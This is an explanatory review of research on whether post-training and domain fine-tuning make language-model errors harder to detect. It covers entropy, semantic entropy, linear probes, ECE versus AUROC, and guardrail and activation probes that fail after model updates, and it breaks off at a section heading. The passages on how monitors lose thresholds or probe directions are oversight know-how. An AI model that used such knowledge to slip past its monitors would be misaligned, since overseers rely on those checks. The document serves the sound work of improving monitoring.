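# Does domain fine-tuning make a language model's mistakes easier or harder to detect?

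## What it means for a mistake to be detectable

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes an answer one token at a time. Its wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, so developers run error monitors alongside the model to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. Many of these monitors use only what the model itself computes, such as the probability it gave the answer or the answer it gives on a second try.

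Nearly every language model in use has had further training after pretraining, and many are also trained on a specialism such as medicine or law. This further training changes both the model's answers and the signals that monitors use to detect mistakes. A model can end up making fewer mistakes while the remaining ones become harder to spot, or the reverse can happen, and experimental results differ on which is more common. The experiments also use different measures of how hard mistakes are to spot, so those measures need to be examined before the results.

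### Training after pretraining

Pretraining on a large collection of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. All later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example inputs paired with the outputs it should give, and is called instruction tuning when the examples are instructions with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which one is judged better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a separate reward model to these preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs.

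Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead of preferences to decide whether the model earns the reward, for example by comparing its answer with the known answer to a maths problem. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as RLHF with a fixed rule in place of the learned reward model. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, and released a copy of the model after each stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Olmo 3* for a model whose pretraining data is also public, and in a separate branch applied RLVR directly to the base model. These releases let researchers compare a model before and after a single stage, which nobody outside the company can do with most commercial models.

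Domain fine-tuning is further training, most often SFT, on material from one field or task. Many developers use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA at rank 32 in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*. For a 3,000 by 3,000 weight matrix, that means training 192,000 numbers instead of nine million.

### Four families of error monitor

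*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual task, which is to predict whether a model's response is right using only the model, the prompt and the response, without a search engine or a second model. Researchers test a monitor by grading a set of responses against reference answers and checking how well the monitor's scores match the grades.

The simplest score is the probability of the answer. For a question x and an answer y made of T tokens, it is the product of the token probabilities:

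$$P(y\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\times p(y_2\mid x,\,y_1)\times\cdots\times p(y_T\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

The product of the token probabilities is tiny for a long answer, whatever its quality, so researchers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) includes this correction in its account of confidence signals. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a length-corrected probability of 0.71.

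Token entropy also takes in the tokens that the model did not choose. At position t it is

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})\,\log p(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the last symbol in each bracket stands for the answer's tokens before position t. A monitor typically averages this entropy over the answer. Two candidate tokens at 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives 0.06. The trouble is that wording raises entropy too. A model may spread its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" when every likely answer names the same city.

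Agreement between samples gets round this. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, with a language model as judge. Semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups:

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x)$$

Here P(c | x) is the share of probability that falls on meaning c. Where a model's probabilities were hidden, Farquhar and colleagues counted the samples in each group instead, and this worked about as well. Ten samples that split six, three and one between three meanings have a semantic entropy of 0.90, and the entropy is zero if all ten agree. The method suits errors that vary between runs. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may answer "KRAS G12C" on one run, which is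 correct, and "KRAS G12D" on the next. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not help with an error the model makes every time.

A linear probe bypasses the output and works on a hidden state, the vector of numbers h that layer ℓ of the model computes at token t:

$$s=\sigma(w\cdot h_{\ell,t}+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The developer collects graded answers and fits the weights w and the constant b so that s is high for one grade and low for the other. Because the weights are fitted to one model's vectors, a change of model disrupts the probe more easily than the other three monitors. Those can be recomputed on any model, and the developer tunes only the threshold at which they raise a flag.

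### Calibration and ranking

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, among predictions with confidence p, a share p is right. Of 100 answers at 0.8, 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the distance from that ideal. It sorts n answers into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

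$$ECE=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m)-conf(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends somewhat on how one divides the predictions into bins. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) adds that ECE is a biased estimate and that the bias can differ from model to model, so small differences in ECE between two models deserve little weight.

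AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) concerns order only. Take one wrong answer and one right answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the monitor scores the wrong one as more suspect, with ties counting half:

$$AUROC=\Pr(s_{wrong}>s_{right})$$

A perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and task that Farquhar and colleagues tried, while the plain entropy of the token sequences and a classifier on the final hidden state each averaged 0.69. Probes can do better if they read the right token. On trivia questions, Orgad and colleagues got 0.71 from a probe on the last token of Mistral-7B's response and 0.85 from one on the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

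A monitor can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a degenerate case in which a model is right 70% of the time and every answer gets a confidence of 0.7, so ECE is zero but AUROC is 0.5. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports the reverse for probes on medical questions, which ranked true statements above false ones well but had a mean ECE of 0.341. Rescaling the probes' outputs cut the mean ECE to 0.135.

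A small worked example shows how fine-tuning could drive the two apart. Suppose a model answers 200 yes-or-no questions, 100 with confidence 0.60 and 100 with confidence 0.90, and suppose it is perfectly calibrated, so that 40 of the first hundred are wrong and 10 of the second. ECE is zero. AUROC comes to 0.70. Now let fine-tuning leave every answer as it was and triple every log-odds, the log-odds of a probability p being log(p / (1 − p)). Tripling the log-odds means cubing the odds:

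| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Less confident answers | odds 1.5, confidence 0.60 | odds 3.375, confidence 0.77 |
| More confident answers | odds 9, confidence 0.90 | odds 729, confidence 0.999 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.135 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Errors flagged by the rule "below 0.70" | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The order of the answers has not changed, so AUROC cannot change either, but the monitor has stopped working. A developer could easily mistake the drop from 100 flags to none for an improvement, since a better model should trigger fewer flags.

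The guarantee about order holds only for questions with two options. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes AUROC as unaffected by a change of temperature, which means scaling a model's log-odds up or down, but this can fail when there are more options. Suppose one question has two options with probabilities 0.52 and 0.48, and another has a top option at 0.40 and ten others at 0.06 each. The same sharpening raises 0.52 to 0.56 and 0.40 to 0.97, so the second answer now ranks above the first. Even uniform sharpening can therefore raise or lower AUROC on open questions or multiple-choice questions with more than two options.

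Outsiders can rarely look up any of this information. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Three ways for a monitor to fail

In the worked example, the ranking holds but the threshold is wrong. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports the same problem after real model updates. Its probes flag harmful prompts rather than wrong answers, but the mechanics are the same. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model and kept the probe and threshold unchanged. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the problem.

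The repair takes little work. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that 1% of them exceeded it. If the developer wants usable probabilities as well as flags, Guo and colleagues recommend rescaling the log-odds with one or two numbers fitted on held-out data. In the worked example, dividing the log-odds by three fully corrects them. Repairing an error monitor takes more work because a fine-tuned model gives new answers, which somebody has to grade before they can serve as a reference, whereas harmless prompts are still harmless after the update.

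A worse case is the loss of the ranking itself. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tests whether agreement between ten samples separates right answers from wrong ones among those to which instruction-tuned models gave a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement barely separated them, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. Part of this comes from the selection, since samples vary little when a model is nearly certain. But entropy at the model's final layer still reached AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73 on the same task, so a different monitor could still partly separate right answers from wrong ones.

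When right and wrong answers get the same scores, changing the threshold doesn't help. The developer needs another signal or has to retrain the model. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) got that signal from a second language model. They fed it the answer and combined a probe on its hidden states with a probe on the first model's. For errors that Llama-3.1-8B had repeated in every sample on a set of science questions, this raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87.

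The remaining failure affects only probes. The signal is still in the hidden states, but fine-tuning has changed its direction, so the old probe is no longer aligned with it. Suppose right and wrong answers form two round clouds of points whose centres lie two standard deviations apart. A probe aimed along the line between the centres has an AUROC of 0.92. If fine-tuning turns that line by 60 degrees, the centres are only one standard deviation apart along the old probe's direction, and its AUROC drops to 0.76. A newly trained probe would get 0.92 again.

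Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how well probes for harmful requests, personal data and similar safety concerns work after a model is updated. After LoRA fine-tuning, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of the comparisons. Storing the weights at lower precision, which changes the model without training it, caused a drop that large in about 2%. Training new probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, as did a method that needs no labels and maps the new hidden states back onto the old ones. The mapping method repaired all 111 of the degraded cases Duan tried it on, though a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or returned above 0.70.

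The old probe's AUROC falls whether fine-tuning removes the signal or moves it, so the drop alone doesn't show which happened. Training a new probe on the fine-tuned model distinguishes the two cases. If the new probe does well, the signal had moved. If it does badly, a linear probe can no longer detect the signal at that layer and token.

### Fewer errors, and different ones

A monitor can also become less useful when nothing about it has changed. Take one that catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 20% of right ones, and apply it to 1,000 answers. If 400 are wrong, it flags 320 of those along with 120 right answers, and its precision, the share of flags that are deserved, is 73%. Now let training cut the errors to 100. The monitor flags 80 wrong answers and 180 right ones, and precision is 31%. In general, with an error rate e, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f,

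$$precision=\frac{e\,c}{e\,c+(1-e)\,f}$$

The number of undetected errors has fallen from 80 to 20, so users are better off. But the person who reviews the flags has a much worse job and may stop taking them seriously. Strong models already have error rates low enough to cause this problem. The largest Tülu 3 model got 6.4% of a set of grade-school maths problems wrong after SFT and 4.5% after RLVR. At those rates, the same monitor would have a precision of 21% after SFT and 16% after RLVR.

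AUROC does not depend on how rare wrong answers are, because it compares one wrong answer with one right answer at a time. For this reason, Hu and colleagues put more weight on a precision-based measure for a dataset on which their models erred less than 10% of the time. Some statisticians object to that reasoning. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that AUROC is not inflated when the event is rare, and that precision-based measures come out lower because they measure something different. That seems right, and it is a reason to use both. A developer can use AUROC to check whether a score separates wrong answers from right ones, and precision at the actual error rate to see how many of the flagged answers would be false alarms.

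The errors left after training may also be harder to detect. Tan and colleagues sorted wrong answers by drawing 15 further samples and checking whether all of them repeated the mistake. Across nine model sizes, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while errors repeated in every sample stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. The repeated errors were harder to detect with every type of detector. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on repeated ones. That drop is largely a result of the sorting, which defines repeated errors as those on which the samples agree. The drops for answer probability (0.82 to 0.63) and a small neural probe (0.92 to 0.79) are stronger evidence that repeated errors are harder to detect.

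Together, the two findings mean a monitor's overall performance can fall even if it detects each kind of error as well as before. Suppose a model makes 30 varying errors and 10 repeated ones, and semantic entropy detects each kind as well as it did for Llama. Its overall AUROC is the average for the two kinds, weighted by their number of errors, which is 0.78. If training removes 28 of the varying errors and none of the repeated ones, the model's accuracy improves a great deal, but the AUROC falls to 0.53.

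It is unclear how much this happens in practice. Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes, rather than one model before and after training, and they leave open what causes repeated errors. Confident mistakes do seem common enough to matter. *HACK* (2025) examined errors that models made on questions they had otherwise shown they could answer. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure.

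This shifting mix of errors is also why Ashukha and colleagues object to comparing error-detection AUROCs between models. Each model makes its own mistakes, so each monitor is tested on a different set of errors. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) partly addresses this objection. It finds a correlation of only 0.03 between accuracy and AUROC across 523 image classifiers, so AUROC does not seem to systematically favor more or less accurate models. But this does not make any particular pair of models comparable. When a fine-tuned model's AUROC differs from its base model's, either the signal or the set of errors may have changed. Separating the two requires scoring both models on questions that both got wrong or both got right.

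## Calibration of base models and their instruction-tuned versions

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) plotted the model's calibration before and after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as evidence that RLHF harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had already examined the same effect in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and proposed adjusting the temperature after RLHF. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite both works for the claim that RLHF "collapses" a model's output distribution, concentrating probability on a few answers.

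If the collapse sharpens the model's answer probabilities to the same degree on every question, a single temperature can undo it, as in the worked example above. A less even change could also destroy the confidence ranking, which no temperature can restore.

### Six pairs of models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B parameters), Qwen3 (4B and 30B) and Gemma 3 (4B and 27B). It tests them on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and takes each model's confidence from the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D.

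Instruction-tuned models normally receive their input in a chat template, a layout with markers that show which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Since the template could itself affect confidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran each tuned model with and without it. The averages over the six pairs were:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
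| Tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Training accounts for 13.1 points of the 15.8-point rise in expected calibration error (ECE) and the template for the other 2.7, and each raised ECE in all six pairs.

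The size of the damage varies a great deal. With the template, ECE went from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma. That Gemma model got 42% of the questions wrong, so an ECE of 0.42 is about what it would have if it gave every chosen answer a confidence near 1. (The paper describes its scores as covering all four options, but the figures for this model fit a calculation on the chosen answer alone.)

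The test set was probably small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in the paper are multiples of 1/285, which is consistent with five questions from each subject. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero, so the base models' true ECE may be below 0.062. But sampling noise can't explain a rise to 0.22.

The comparison doesn't show which stage of training harms calibration. The paper uses "instruction tuning" for all training between the base model and the released one, which usually includes preference training or reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning.

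### Answers that the model treats as its own

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried three ways of asking. The first, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the word "true" when the prompt asks whether an answer is correct. In the second, the model states its confidence as a percentage, and in the third it picks one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The researchers asked about each question's four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers the model judged were wrong.

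They then varied only who appeared to have given the answer, by placing it either in the assistant's turn or in the user's. The mean ECE was:

| | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Tuned, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Tuned, answer in the user's turn | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Tuned models assigned higher confidence to the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. The paper calls this ownership bias. It also appeared on grade-school maths, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same bias, with gaps of 8 points for P(True) and 22 for phrases.

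This is the opposite of what one would expect from sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. One small confound is that the prompts for percentages and phrases asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, which may account for part of the gap.

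Moving the answer to the user's turn needs no training and, for P(True), removes about half of the gap between tuned and base models. It is less clear whether this also helps to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the paper reports no AUROC. It does note that the bias was strongest for a group of wrong answers that received near-zero confidence in the user's turn and up to 60% in the assistant's. That pattern would harm the ranking of answers by confidence as well as the calibration.

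### Why a base model should be calibrated

It is surprising that base models are calibrated, since nobody trains them to be. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation that applies to meanings as well as single tokens. They sample 50 answers to a question and group them by meaning, as for semantic entropy. They treat the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 samples name Paris, the confidence is 0.7. The model is calibrated over meanings if this confidence matches how often the largest group is right.

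Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Now scale down the probability of every answer in the largest group until the group's total is 0.6, and scale up all other answers to match. The part of the loss that depends on this split falls:

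$$-0.6\log 0.7-0.4\log 0.3=0.696\quad\longrightarrow\quad -0.6\log 0.6-0.4\log 0.4=0.673$$

So a miscalibrated model could have had a lower loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no reweighting of this kind, by a factor that depends only on the confidence, would lower its loss.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the improvement. For that, the paper assumes that pretraining leaves no easy gains unused, which proofs only partly support. The improvement must also be easy to make. To make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, the model must adjust its probabilities from the first token on, which requires some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up at "Paris". The paper proves that if the model has such an estimate at every step, a small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment.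 The estimates are of the model's own likely answer, so they don't require knowing the right one.

This implies that calibration should hold when a model can tell from the question alone what it will probably answer, and may fail when the model has to work out the answer by reasoning. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and maths, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on maths problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only modestly more common than the others.

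Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by training small LoRA adapters to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model and three answer styles, calibration was better where the adapter predicted the distribution better.

RLHF, DPO and RLVR do not minimise cross-entropy on reference text, so the argument doesn't cover them. A simple case shows what can go wrong with rewards. Take a set of questions that look alike to the model, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and the model gives A with probability q, its expected reward is

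$$0.6\,q+0.4\,(1-q)=0.4+0.2\,q$$

which is highest at q = 1. Cross-entropy would be lowest at q = 0.6. In practice developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which softens the pull towards certainty. Nakkiran and colleagues are careful to say that their theory permits calibration after these kinds of training and merely gives no reason to expect it.

Comparisons between stages of training mostly agree with this. For Mistral-7B, Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version trained with SFT and then DPO was badly miscalibrated, while the base model and the SFT-only version were better calibrated. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B from the maker of Tülu 3 on medical exam questions. ECE was 14.9% after SFT, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after RLVR. Most of the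 measured increase came with DPO, but RLVR was applied last, to a model that was already overconfident.

### Supervised fine-tuning is not harmless

An ECE of 14.9% after SFT alone is still high. Luo and colleagues don't report the matching base model's ECE, but the slightly older Llama-3-8B base model had 9.5% on the same dataset. SFT uses cross-entropy, so on a quick reading of the theory it should not have worsened calibration.

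Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared released base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU and found the tuned ones overconfident, whichever instruction data the developer had used. They then ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on three instruction datasets, without any preference training. Llama 3 8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.113 after training on Alpaca but 0.038 after training on OpenHermes. Gemma 2 2B had an ECE between 0.34 and 0.35 with all three datasets. SFT alone can therefore leave a model badly calibrated, and the size of the error depends on both the data and the model.

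Huang and colleagues start their explanation from the fact that the developer trains the model on instructions with good responses but measures its calibration on something else, such as exam questions. They borrow a mathematical bound on a model's error on such new data. The bound grows when the features the model computes from its input become more alike and so carry overlapping information. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, and Huang and colleagues conclude that this is why calibration suffers.

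The bound supports a weaker conclusion. It is an upper limit, so a larger value allows more error but does not cause it. Its proof also assumes that pairs of features follow a normal distribution. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether models with less diverse features were worse calibrated.

The mismatch seems a good explanation, and it removes most of the conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues. Their theory predicts calibration only on data like the training data, and they name TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a case where they would expect even a base model to be miscalibrated. Exam questions resemble text in the internet data used to train a base model, but they may be very different from the examples in an instruction dataset. SFT can therefore minimise cross-entropy on its own data and still worsen the model's calibration on other data. The two papers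 also measured different things, since Nakkiran and colleagues sampled whole answers while Huang and colleagues used multiple-choice benchmarks.

### The contrary result from Qwen3

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) report the opposite of the findings above in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They evaluated 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. They state that post-training lowered ECE and raised AUROC relative to the base versions of Qwen3 on all three of their confidence measures.

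The measures differ a good deal. Token probability is the length-corrected probability of the whole response, including a short explanation that comes before the answer. Numerical confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model states after its answer. Linguistic confidence comes from a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, which reads the response and scores how sure it sounds from words like "probably". The full results cover six sizes of Qwen3 in both versions, and they average as follows:

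| | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | AUROC, base | AUROC, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Numerical confidence | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linguistic confidence | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row contradicts the paper's summary. ECE for token probability got worse at all six sizes, rising from 0.324 to 0.418 for the 4-billion-parameter model, for example. The Qwen3 results on this measure agree with the rest of the literature. ECE for numerical confidence improved at all six sizes, while ECE for linguistic confidence improved at four and worsened at two.

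The results for stated confidence still conflict. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, post-training made ECE much worse. For Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, ECE rose from 0.45 to 0.65 in their study (with the answer in the assistant's turn) but fell from 0.40 to 0.37 in the study by Tao and colleagues. The choice of model therefore can't be the main explanation for the conflict.

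The difference in prompts is a more plausible explanation. Tao and colleagues had the model explain its reasoning, pick an answer and then rate that answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had it rate all four options, most of which were wrong and many of which it would never have picked. A tuned model that overrates any answer in the assistant's turn does very badly at rating all four options but may do tolerably at rating only the answer it picked.

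The prompt of Tao and colleagues also favours tuned models because it asks for a fixed format and for hedging where appropriate, and post-training teaches models to follow such instructions. Tao and colleagues dropped responses from which they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence, an average of 17% across all models. If base models lost more responses than tuned ones, or different kinds, the two versions were not scored on the same questions.

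Higher accuracy explains some of the improvement too. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so ECE falls when accuracy rises and confidence doesn't change. Across the six pairs, mean accuracy rose by 2.1 points and ECE for numerical confidence fell by 4.8. If these models were overconfident at every level, better answers account for a little under half of the drop in ECE.

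None of this accounts for the AUROC results, which matter more for detecting mistakes. AUROC rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and both exceptions were at the smallest size. Post-training made Qwen3's token-probability confidence less well calibrated but more useful for ranking answers. A developer who looked only at ECE would conclude that the monitor had got worse, when it only needed a new threshold. An AUROC of 0.64 is still poor, though, and the base models' 0.57 may be low because the confidence measure averages over every token of the explanation.

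Instruction tuning doesn't always improve how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. Cox and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with the chat version, which was trained with RLHF, on two sets of factual questions. They drew 12 answers per question and used how much the answers differed in meaning to predict errors. AUROC, which the paper calls "calibration", was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model on the trivia set, and 0.778 and 0.681 on the other. Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases of the question raised the chat model's AUROC to 0.836 and 0.731, recovering about half of the difference, but barely helped the base model.

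This fits the idea of collapse. If training has narrowed the distribution of answers, repeated samples agree too often for their agreement to be as informative, but rewording the question can still reveal an unstable answer. The difference may also come from the models themselves, since Llama 2 and Qwen3 come from different developers and are about two years apart. No study here measured both sample agreement and token probability on the same pair of base and instruction-tuned models, so it remains unclear whether the difference comes from the signal or the model.

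### Two repairs

Label smoothing changes the training. In ordinary SFT, the loss for each token is lowest when the model gives a probability of 1 to the token in the example. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the training target keeps 90% on that token and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the vocabulary, so certainty no longer pays. Huang and colleagues report these changes in ECE on MMLU when they added smoothing to SFT:

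| | Alpaca | Tülu 3 mixture | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by about one point at most. Smoothing helped less for the smaller Llama 3 models, with one and three billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to small hidden states combined with a large vocabulary, which limit how low the entropy of the model's predictions can go. Because these models cannot become very confident, smoothing has little overconfidence to correct.

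Gemma 2 2B does not fit this account well, since it is small and has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet gained the most. The paper attributes this to a feature of Gemma 2 that caps the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. But a cap should limit confidence, so it is hard to see why it would make overconfidence easier. The repair works well in these tests, even if the explanation of its limits is doubtful.

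Only someone training the model can use label smoothing. Luo and colleagues instead adjust a finished model, using its base version as a reference. They fit one temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's on a set of questions, without needing the correct answers. If a question has two options and the base model gives one a probability of 0.7 while the tuned model gives it 0.95, a temperature of about 3.5 makes the two probabilities match.

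This goes wrong when the two models give different answers. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.6 to answer A, and the tuned model assigns 0.95 to answer B. No temperature can make the tuned model rank A above B, so the closest match is an even split, which requires an infinite temperature. A few such questions push the fitted temperature far too high and leave the tuned model underconfident. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models give the same answer, a method they call Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment.

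On MMLU, the method lowered the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6% and that of Llama 3 70B from 12.9% to 7.8%. Fitting a temperature on a small set of questions with known answers gave ECEs of 9.7% and 8.4%. The base model can come from another family. With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. For the Llama-3.1-8B versions from different stages of training, the method reduced ECE to between 4.6% and 6.0%, regardless of the starting value.

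One weakness of the method is that it fits its temperature on questions where the two models agree, which are probably the easier ones. It then applies that temperature to every question, including those where post-training changed the answer, which may well be where a developer most needs a warning.

The results also support much of the early hope for temperature scaling. Using a single temperature per task removes more than half of the overconfidence in most of these models. Some of the remaining ECE on MMLU is probably noise, because Luo and colleagues compute it separately for each of the 57 subjects and then average the values.

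Temperature scaling does little to improve how answers are ranked by confidence, though. Luo and colleagues show that after recalibration, the answers above any given confidence threshold are more often right, because many overconfident answers now fall below it. Raising the threshold without recalibrating would also exclude many of those answers.

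## Confident wrong answers on factual questions after post-training

Calibration error is an average over all answers, so it reveals little about the errors that matter most for monitoring. A confidence threshold catches a wrong answer to which the model assigns a probability of 0.4, but a wrong answer at 0.97 passes almost any threshold a developer would choose. *The Alignment Paradox* counts these near-certain errors before and after post-training.

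### Five pairs of models

The study compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It uses 12,509 questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure people and works, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, a set written by trivia enthusiasts. The researchers took the length-corrected probability of each answer as its confidence and called an answer near-certain at 0.95 or above. The changes from base to tuned model were:

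| | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 52.3% → 41.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 45.9% → 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 55.3% → 45.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 57.7% → 47.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 51.0% → 43.4% |

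After tuning, near-certain wrong answers became 10 to 35 times as common. Near-certain right answers increased by a much smaller factor, so a confidence of 0.95 is far weaker evidence that a tuned model's answer is right.

Sharpening alone could produce this pattern. If training raises the confidence of some answers from 0.8 to 0.95, the near-certain group gains answers that were always less reliable, and a higher threshold would remove them again. The counts allow a rough check on whether the ranking got worse too. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the shares of right and wrong answers above 0.95 determine the AUROC. On this assumption, AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.79 for Mistral 7B, from 0.89 to 0.84 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.88 to 0.85 for Qwen3 14B, but rises by 0.02 or 0.03 for the other two models. The estimates depend heavily on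 the shape of the curves, but they suggest that most of the surge is a shift in confidence levels and that ranking also got somewhat worse in three of the five models.

### How firm the counts are

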